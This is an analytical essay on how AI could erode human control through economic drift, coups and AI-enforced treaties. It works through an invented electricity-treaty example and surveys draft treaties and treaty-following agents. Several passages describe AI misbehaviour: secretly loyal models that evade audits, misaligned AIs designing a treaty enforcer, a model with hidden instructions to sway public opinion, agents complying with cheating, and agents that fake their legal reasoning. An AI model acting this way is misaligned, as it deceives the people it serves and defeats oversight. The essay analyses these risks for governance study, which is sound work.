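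### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. People earn wages by producing things, and firms decide what to produce next based on what people buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do that part as well. If it did most work better and more cheaply than people, wages would disappear, and most people would lose their means of influencing what the economy produces.

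Firms would have strong reasons to hand control to AI. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that does not. Training a human expert takes years, while copying a trained AI takes very little time, and employers owe no payroll taxes or minimum wage for software. The expectation of automation also encourages it. If students believe that machines will be running power grids in ten years, few will train as grid engineers, giving the grid company more reason to buy the machines.

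In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the share reaches zero. If the model is right, workers could enjoy several good years while losing the basis of their bargaining power.

The argument about culture borrows from biology. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and some help the people who hold them while others are more like parasites. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, circulate and consume ideas would remove that limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote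 about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1, would fall into a Sydney-like manner after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but it shows a pattern of behaviour passing between AI systems partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

States depend on their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. Oil-rich "rentier" states need less tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might also listen to its citizens less. Soldiers can also refuse an order, or stand aside while a government falls, and automated forces that worked as intended would do neither. AI that drafted and interpreted laws could make them too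 complex for anyone to use without AI. Voters might still choose their politicians, but the politicians would ask AI what to enact, how to word it and what the existing law was.

The comparison with oil is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income, at least for some decades. But Norway still needed its citizens to run its ministries and army, while the paper's claim is about a state that would not need its citizens for this work.

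### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than before but live within states where their cultures are marginal. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop maintaining things that only people need.

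Under relative disempowerment, household electricity bills might fall every year, but no ministry could any longer decide where the power went. Disempowerment would become absolute if data centres outbid households for power and some homes went without. The relative version is harder to recognise because growth, prices and wages may all look good. It need not become absolute, but the paper still counts it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals of its own choosing.

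*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, places the danger at the point where people permanently lose the means to change objectives, rules and authority. Handing a task such as running a power grid to machines is not in itself a loss of control if people can still change these.

### How the loss spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to rein in the economy, or on voters to rein in the state, because influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also weaken another. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI. This solves the problem of lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state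 that no longer depends on them. The same incentives also act on firms, ministries and media companies at the same time, so there may be no institution left that can correct the others.

On this view, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the drift. Governments could require human oversight or tax AI revenues, but the more these measures cost companies, the more reason companies have to evade them. Countries that hold back alone may fall behind, and the strongest economies could be those where people have the least say. The part of the argument most relevant to treaties is that states would face a similar pressure in defence, economic planning and diplomacy, where the first to rely on AI could gain an advantage over the rest.

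### Measurable goals and automated companies

Two essays from the online discussion of AI risk had already set out much of the mechanism. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. Someone who wants Bob's vote can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether his vote would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes people far better at achieving measurable goals, so institutions increasingly pursue them. Police forces, for instance, reduce the number of reported crimes, eventually by discouraging reports.

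For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually this also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand it to machines that pursue measurable goals of their own. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since they really are getting richer. Some states may try to slow this process, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. The second half of the essay covers AI systems that do seek influence, and its outcome is much closer to a takeover.

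Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which several firms sell software that advises managers and turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that use it make deals faster, so others have to follow. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can sue them for doing harm because they sell people wonderful things at very low prices. By the time people are sure the companies are working against their interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Water, farmland and eventually oxygen run out.

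Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, governments demand better reports, and some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition drives them all. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. One may wander off and different people may take the lead, but the group still gets there. Correcting one AI system or one company would therefore change little. Critch would rather reduce the competitive pressure or improve how the competitors bargain.

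Readers of the story asked how it could happen if each company's AI really served its shareholders, since the AI would presumably tell the board what was going on. Critch answered that the board would at first meet its automated chief executive regularly, then find that the meetings slowed the company down and tell it to stop asking. The AI might warn the board of the consequences, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would wish that the others would slow down too, but no one would manage to arrange it. On this account, the disaster happens because people fail to agree to slow down. A treaty is that kind of agreement, so the effect of treaties on the drift depends heavily on their terms.

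### From companies to treaties

None of these works describes a treaty that gradually gives control to machines. Extending the argument to treaties is an untested inference from their claims about competition.

The argument starts with states that do better because they delegate tasks to AI. One government's software goes through satellite pictures overnight and spots a treaty violation that another government's analysts would need a month to find. An automated trade office reroutes grain as soon as a port closes. In a crisis, a state that can respond in seconds has an advantage over one whose ministers have to meet first. Other states see these advantages and start delegating the same tasks to AI.

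Agreements then turn the practice into a standard. States that want to work together need common data formats, rules of evidence and response times. If a treaty requires each party to respond to a fault within two seconds, no person can take part in the response, even though nothing in the text mentions removing people. A government that prefers human operators would then have to break the agreement to keep them. When the treaty comes up for renewal, negotiators compare the new draft with current practice, and few will compare it with practice twenty-five years earlier.

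But an agreement could also stop the drift. If two countries both promised to keep trained staff who could run their systems by hand, neither would gain an advantage by dismissing them. Kulveit and colleagues say their remedies depend on international coordination. The worry about treaties therefore applies only to agreements designed around speed and cost, without regard to whether people could still run things differently.

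### An electricity agreement through five renewals

The countries and numbers in this example are invented. North has hydroelectric dams, and South has wind farms and gas plants. Together they use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. They sign a five-year agreement to run their grids from a joint control room, where an AI dispatcher recommends which plants to run and human operators decide.

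During the first term the operators overrule the dispatcher 200 times. Engineers review these cases and find that the operators were right in 120 of them. Suppose that each correct decision saves €1 million and each mistake costs €1 million. Overruling the machine then saves €120 million and loses €80 million, a net gain of €40 million. The staff who check its recommendations cost €30 million, so employing them saves €10 million overall.

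At the first renewal, the two governments let the dispatcher act by itself unless an operator stops it. It reacts faster than people do, and countries that have already made this change have cheaper power. Over the next five years the software improves, while the operators get less practice. They again overrule it 200 times but are right in only 90 cases. Their overrides lose a net €20 million, or €50 million including the cost of the staff.

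The second renewal follows from those figures. Operators may now intervene only in a declared emergency, and most of them take early retirement.

Then, in a very cold January, ministers spend nine hours arguing about whose customers to cut off. Nobody wants to repeat this, so the third renewal lets the dispatcher ration power by formula. Hospitals come first, then a basic allowance for every home. The rest goes to whoever would lose the most money per megawatt-hour not supplied, usually data centres.

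The fourth renewal deals with reserve plants. Alone, each country would need 5 gigawatts of reserves for its worst days. If those days are independent of each other, the two countries together need only about √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 gigawatts, because they will rarely both be short at once. They close the other 2.9 gigawatts. Savings like this are an ordinary reason for connecting grids, but each country now has only about 3.5 gigawatts of its own and would be 1.5 gigawatts short if it left.

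Before the fifth renewal, South elects a government that has promised to move a tenth of the data centres' power to home heating. Hardly anyone in the ministry has run a grid, so the new minister asks an AI adviser what to do. The adviser replies honestly that North will not agree to change the formula, and that leaving would mean several winters of blackouts while South built plants and trained operators. The government signs the new text, which renews automatically unless both parliaments object and still lets either country withdraw at a year's notice.

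Nobody in this story lies, and the electricity supply is excellent throughout, but South has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense because it can no longer change how the power is shared. The decisive mistake came at the second renewal. In their review, the engineers counted what the operators did for cost and reliability. They gave no value to having people who could run the grid for some other purpose, because no government had yet asked them to do so. This is an ordinary example of the problem Christiano describes with measurable goals.

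The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Keeping the operators would have cost €50 million over five years, or €10 million a year. Spread over 400 billion kilowatt-hours, that comes to ten cents a year for a household that uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours. This is too little to drive industries out of a country, so competition did not force North and South to let their operators go. A parliament that understood what it was buying could have kept them for almost nothing. Drift of this sort results more from inattention than from competitive pressure. Pressure could matter much more in missile defence, where a few seconds might decide the outcome, or in industries where human staff make up a large part of the cost.

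### Small harms that end in a collapse

Drift can also end in a sudden breakdown. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI weaken economic, political and military systems over the years, until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh models this on the way failures spread through networks, as when the loss of one power station overloads others and brings down a grid.

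The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. Several come from deliberate misuse of AI, which sets the scenario apart from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, spread across many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small causes feed back on one another until the effect is out of proportion to any of them.

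On Kulveit and colleagues' account, people in North and South would have lost something important even if the agreement worked perfectly for a century. On Kasirzadeh's account, the trouble is that both countries run the same software with fewer spare plants, so one fault or attack could black out both. Keeping some reserve plants under national control would help with either problem. A sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that both accounts take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

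### Attempts to measure it

No one has yet measured gradual disempowerment in a whole country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. They admit that it is hard to tell helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence.

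The largest measurements so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or get them to act against their own values. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. The study measured potential harm from the text of conversations, so it cannot show how many people were harmed.

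Deferring to an AI does not count as disempowerment in that study unless it leads to one of the three distortions. By this standard the minister in South is fully empowered, since the adviser told the truth and the minister understood it. The researchers call what they measured situational disempowerment and describe the kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural. They link the two by suggesting that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs, and only later with AIs acting alone. The data therefore give some evidence of how officials might come to rely on their advisers, but very little evidence of what happens to a state. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches a set of lessons in AI literacy to the same three distortions, but its author made the match after reading the study and warns that it may be a rationalisation.

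Work on governments is still conceptual. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which each decision that bypasses people leaves institutions less able to exercise judgement, which gives them a reason to bypass people again. The loop settles into a state where people keep their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest the machines' decisions. The drop in the operators' success rate from 60% to 45% in the electricity example is an instance of the same loop. The paper has no data on how fast the loop would run in a real ministry, or whether training could reverse it.

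Military AI is in a similar position. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the field still needs a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and suggests that long-term studies or forecasts from past data might detect it before its worst effects arrive. A record of how often human operators were right when they overruled a machine would provide some of that data and be easy to keep.

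### Would good advisers raise the alarm?

The main objection to this view is that it underrates how useful honest AI would be. If AI systems really served their users, a president or a chief executive could ask whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and choose a different one if it would. They would not need public spirit or coordination to do this, because people with power generally want to keep it. AI could also help people reach agreements they could not have worked out alone. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons to think the problem might solve itself.

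*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI that handled hard problems better might increase their effective control over events. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerged.

Two of the paper's authors have answered the objection in online discussions. One doubts that leaders are as free as it assumes, because presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the needs of the institutions they nominally run. Companies and governments also build AI to serve their own purposes, so an AI adviser in a government system might be able to tell an official that the state was drifting out of human control but not how to change the state. The other author argues that an organisation that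 waits days for a real meeting will lose to one that uses AI to simulate the meeting in seconds.

The second author illustrates this with two rival teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The author predicts that Team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be running it.

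A critic asked why only one team could survive, and this seems to be the central question for treaties. If A and B can sign an agreement, they can write Team B's condition into it and bind both sides, and an adviser that served its users well ought to suggest this. The reply to the critic is much stronger when a rival stays outside the agreement, or when an adviser works for a ministry whose interests differ from the public's. A truthful warning can also come too late. South's adviser gave one at the fifth renewal, when leaving would have meant years of blackouts. The warning was needed at the second renewal, when the remedy cost ten cents per household, but an adviser told only to cut costs might not have given it then.

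Estimates of the danger differ widely. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, a figure that covers more than gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that the risk is about a tenth of that from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of power. These are all personal judgements, and the measurements so far do little to narrow the range.

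Part of the disagreement is over whether owning the AIs would protect people. In an interview with Duvenaud, Wiblin asked why people should worry if they owned all the AIs, since the profits would make them richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that trying to set up such protections was a great idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a warning from the writer Beren Millidge that owning capital may not be enough when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

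## The view that the machines would entrench their owners

A third group of writers expects AI to shift power from some people to others, as happened when England's landed aristocrats lost theirs. They think the machines would work as intended and do what their owners told them. An agreement enforced by such machines could leave a few people in command on each side and give everyone else no way to change it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) writes that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed political dangers of this kind.

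### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three mechanisms that could let a small group seize a state. The most direct is to replace officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order, with AI loyal to the group's leaders. Anyone planning a coup today needs many helpers, any of whom may warn somebody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have to know about a plot and that each has a 1% chance of warning parliament in time. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody warns parliament in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people have to know, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are not independent, and plenty of military coups have succeeded. But the number of people who have to cooperate still matters a great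 deal.

A regime would also need fewer people to stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that mass surveillance also spreads outside traditionally authoritarian states.

Another mechanism is the secret loyalty, in which a model appears to work normally for its users while covertly serving one person or group. *AI 2027* describes how a company executive and a few security staff could make one generation of models loyal to themselves and have it build the next generation the same way, until secretly loyal systems are running ministries and armies. This might not be illegal. If a company's published rules tell its models to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly obedient. The first test models with a narrow secret loyalty now exist, and *Narrow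 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) warns that audits from the outside can miss it. Nobody has shown that a loyalty broad enough to steer a government would be as hard to find.

The third mechanism is exclusive access to the best advice. A group that controlled the strongest model could keep it from its opponents, or let them use a version that gave them subtly bad advice. This could matter a lot for treaties, because a parliament can't judge a long technical annex unless its advisers are about as good as those who drafted it.

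In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how democracy might survive in form. Elections would go to whichever candidate offered the nicest material benefits, while a handful of people decided foreign policy and investment. Voters would go along with this because they were getting rich. As her interviewer, Qureshi, summarizes her argument, an outright seizure of power would be easier because economic dependence would weaken resistance and a confused public would fail to notice. She accepts that almost everyone would lose from this, including some of today's elites, and so would have a reason to oppose it.

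### What a treaty would add

A group that had seized power would still have to worry about rivals abroad building better AI and successors at home undoing its work. A treaty could help with both. Nobody has drafted one for this purpose, but a ruling group would likely want one clause recognising a named body in each country as the lawful controller of that country's compute, and another forbidding anyone else to train a competing system, probably on grounds of safety. Binding successors would take little extra drafting, because treaties bind states and a new government normally inherits the old one's obligations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar move, in which leading countries or companies use temporary influence over national and international regulation to make their lead permanent.

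The Non-Proliferation Treaty already does something like this for nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. India has long called it discriminatory, yet most countries joined because they too were safer with fewer nuclear powers. A ban on rival AI systems could look just as reasonable, and it might be. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the position of states, regardless of who governs them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia took over its place as a nuclear-weapon state.

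At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to protect other European rulers from revolution, by force if necessary, and the next year Austrian troops ended constitutional government in Naples. But each intervention required soldiers, money and a new decision by the monarchs, and in 1830 they did not intervene when the French replaced their king. A treaty-bound AI that already ran both sides' compute and weapons would not need a new decision each time.

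### The Oversight Committee

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one arrange the treaty, describes such a group in detail. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It controls the models through the Spec, a document that sets out their goals and rules. Changes to the Spec need the full committee's approval, and the committee's formal orders override those of any one leader. Members can read logs of one another's conversations with the most powerful models, so that nobody can get superhuman help with a plot against the rest. Some members still fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back partly because their allies, or the AIs, might betray them.

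These rules protect the members from one another much better than they protect the public. During the 2028 election, voters ask who controls the AIs, and the Vice President, who is running for President, vaguely describes the committee as experts and technocrats. When his opponent calls for Congress to take charge, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. He trails badly in March but leads by five points in September, partly because of the peace treaty. The public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. A majority of the committee keeps the election mostly fair by giving both candidates the same AI help, but a different majority could have decided otherwise.

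It is less clear who would command Consensus-1, the treaty's enforcer. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order, so even the committee cannot make it break the agreed terms. The committee's power lies in accepting those terms and directing whatever they leave open. Much then depends on whom Consensus-1 would treat as "America" if the committee and Congress disagreed. If the treaty named the committee, the committee could continue to give the machine orders even after an election replaced the government. The committee could lose its position through ordinary constitutional means if the treaty instead named whatever government the Constitution produced.

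Kokotajlo and colleagues think a committee with this much power could not leave democracy mostly alone indefinitely. It would eventually have to give up control of the AIs or use them to end democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. A split committee would help democracy survive, because members who favoured democracy could alert Congress and the AIs would not all be working for one side. But some members might fear that sharing power would let investigators aided by superintelligence discover their past crimes. The struggle would probably be over in 2028, the year of the treaty, even if outsiders learned the result much later.

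### Rulers who live off AI

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a group that faced no opposition would have little reason to treat everyone else well. It might still do so. They make the same comparison with oil states as the drift view does, and add that AI, unlike oil, would not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes in 2022 supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

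People whose taxes the state did not need could still threaten its rulers' hold on power. Drago and Laine show how much this can matter with a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had one autocrat for decades, and each had a resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

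Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers with advanced AI. Surveillance could spot most threats early, cheap drones could defeat an uprising, and a ruler who had made concessions under pressure could withdraw them later. A treaty in which rulers promised to help one another against revolts would weaken the threat further. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries whose democracies were already fairly strong did not. A country that signed a treaty while its parliament still had real power would therefore be in a much better position than one that signed after a coup.

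### When alignment makes things worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a group can reliably use AI to take over a country only if the AI does what the group wants. They call this a dilemma, since misaligned AI could disempower humanity and aligned AI could let a few people do so, but they go on to describe it as a trade-off that depends on the circumstances. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, although some methods could in principle reduce the first danger without adding to the second.

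This view differs from the drift view on who would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that most people could lose their influence by drift but does not see why the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would lose theirs too. They would own the assets that produced the income, and if AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The leaders would also be few enough to reach agreements among themselves. On this argument, a treaty that stopped the competition could save the leaders from the drift without returning any power to the public.

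*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. An AI-enforced treaty could make them fail, but only if its machines recognised the ruling group's authority whatever courts and voters decided. An agreement that only limited the number of AI companies would fall far short of that.

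### Commanders who cannot check their advisers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that such rulers would be in command. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he argues that an AI that controlled a dictator's information could turn the dictator into a puppet. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, quotes him as saying that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". Fear and punishment, which control human subordinates, do not work on software. In an interview published as Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

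The Roman emperor Tiberius moved to Capri and came to rely heavily on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news of Rome. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter exposing Sejanus's plot, and Sejanus was dead soon afterwards. Antonia could warn Tiberius because she had a way to reach him that did not go through Sejanus. A ruler who had replaced every official with copies of one model might have no independent source of warning.

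One answer, which Davidson also gives to the drift view, is that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time. That is persuasive if the leader knows the adviser is honest. But a group plotting in secret could not ask many people to examine its AI, so it would have difficulty checking this. It might end up serving a misaligned system, or another person to whom the system was secretly loyal. Harari's argument therefore gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate, but it offers little comfort to the public, who would still be powerless in either case.

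### Protections and their weak points

*AI 2027* also proposes ways to stop a small group from taking over. Developers could train AI to obey both the law and its owners, and test military systems thoroughly to make sure they would not help with a coup. AI researchers could refuse to change the goals of future models in secret. Companies could publish the principles their models follow when giving advice, share some capabilities widely so that no faction had much better ones than the rest, and allow the most dangerous uses only while many people watched.

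80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in power could remove any of these protections that became inconvenient. It also says that badly executed efforts to prevent a concentration of power could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. A rule that AI must obey the law has a further weakness with treaties, because an agreement is usually binding law once a parliament has ratified it, and a law-abiding AI would help to enforce it. Publishing a model's rules helps outsiders to criticise them, but a company cannot yet verify that training has made the model follow them.

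Shared access carries a different risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that if several people had an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, any one of them might try. Sharing also makes verification harder, because inspectors can monitor ten data centres much more easily than ten thousand. A treaty designed to be easy to check would therefore tend to leave fewer people in control of compute, even if nobody involved wanted more power.

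Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that in a disputed election or a constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best reading of the law or stay out and leave the dispute to human soldiers. An AI running a shared power grid could not stay out so easily. If two rival governments sent it conflicting instructions about whom to supply, it would have to obey one government or keep the old settings, which would favour whoever had chosen them.

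## The view that agreements built with AI are a safeguard

A country that slows its AI development alone gains very little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and no one else did, the next competitor would probably need only a couple of years. The company boards in Critch's story face the same problem.

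Proponents of this view believe that the way to end a race is an agreement, and that AI might overcome the distrust that prevents agreement. Some would have AI agents obey the treaty text directly, while others would leave every important decision to human inspectors and governments.

### From a specification to a treaty

AI companies already train their models to follow written rules like OpenBrain's Spec. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a Spec can also align it to a treaty. Consensus-1 is based on this reasoning, but it goes wrong in the stories because some of the AIs that design it are pursuing their own goals. The appendix presents the technique as an opportunity, and if people could check the AIs' work, it might end an arms race that diplomats could not.

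In *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Unification by treaty", the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether several powers with advanced AI might join into a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. They would have a lot to gain, including fewer wars and more careful development of even better AI, but large gains are often not enough to secure an agreement. Two nuclear rivals might both be better off without their bombs and still keep them, because each fears that the other would hide a few. Inspectors are expensive, may steal secrets, and can miss what a government has hidden well, so much depends on whether AI makes checking and enforcement cheaper. An agreement that its parties could never break would itself be a kind of singleton, so the idea carries a risk of lock-in.

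### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes something more modest than Consensus-1. A treaty-following agent would work for one government, perhaps in a ministry or an intelligence service. It would follow that government's instructions but refuse any that breached a particular treaty. It would not have to enforce the treaty on anyone else.

The proposal responds to a problem that AI agents create for honest governments. Suppose country A has promised not to attack country B's power grid, and one of A's agents attacks it anyway because it calculates the attack would help A. Country B can't tell whether an official ordered the attack and will probably assume that one did. An AI trained only to be loyal also lacks the reasons a human official might have to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi call such agents "henchmen". They cite experiments in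 which people delegated tasks and hinted that they wanted cheating, and machines complied much more often than humans did.

Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, a treaty-following agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for any clause that the plan might breach and consider the clause's plausible readings. If the text didn't settle the question, it could consult past rulings or other international law. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty and compare this with the legal risk the parties had agreed to accept. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and look for another way to reach the goal.

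In the invented electricity agreement between North and South, South's minister might order an agent in the ministry to move a tenth of the data centres' power to home heating, having won an election on that promise. The agent would refuse because the order conflicts with the rationing formula. That refusal would reassure North but frustrate South's voters. South could still switch the agent off and give the job to a person, though this would break the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi think governments should always be able to stop their agents at a moment's notice, and the parties could amend the treaty in the usual way. This makes the scheme much easier to reverse than Consensus-1. But they also suggest that it could make a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". That would appeal to weaker countries, but it would also make a bad promise just as hard to withdraw.

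To decide what the treaty means, the agents could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention, under which they would read its words in good faith, by their ordinary meaning in context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. They would also have to consider how the parties have applied the treaty since, and a government could falsify that record. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots tell their users. Someone could flood the internet in the same way with false evidence of how states understand a treaty. Alternatively, the treaty could create its own court or panel of human arbitrators to rule on disputes. This body could also decide hypothetical cases in advance, which would give the agents rulings to follow.

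Even honest agents on the two sides might read a clause differently. A government's lawyers often look for the most favourable reading they can defend, rather than the best reading, as a neutral judge would, and governments would probably want the same from their agents. The parties might tolerate small differences in order to have a treaty, and send serious ones to the arbitrators. If the arbitrators' rulings moved too far from what the governments had meant, the governments might leave the treaty.

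AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented case before a mock international court. The briefs received average to superior scores, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. Showing that an agent's written reasoning produced its decision is harder. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked chatbots about customary international law, the unwritten rules that follow from what states do and accept as law. The chatbots described the correct method for identifying such rules, but further questions showed that they had not used it. An agent trained to please its government might similarly produce a convincing argument for whatever the government wanted. Several agents might also divide up a task so that each judged its own part lawful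 while the whole breached the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for the scheme and favour giving independent human experts the final say on interpretation.

### A ban enforced by inspectors

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would do this mainly by limiting training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones are unrestricted.

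Each country would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to a declared site that inspectors can reach. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 does up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the ban with a group of chips small enough to escape inspection would therefore be very slow.

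This works only while training methods stay roughly the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it in a week on undeclared chips. The draft therefore also bans research into better methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

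An Executive Council would control the terms. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new policy. A technical body would do the daily work, and in an emergency its Director-General could change the limits immediately. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, which guards against the kind of drift North and South suffered. Other countries could join the treaty, but the Council would decide which of them could take part in its discussions.

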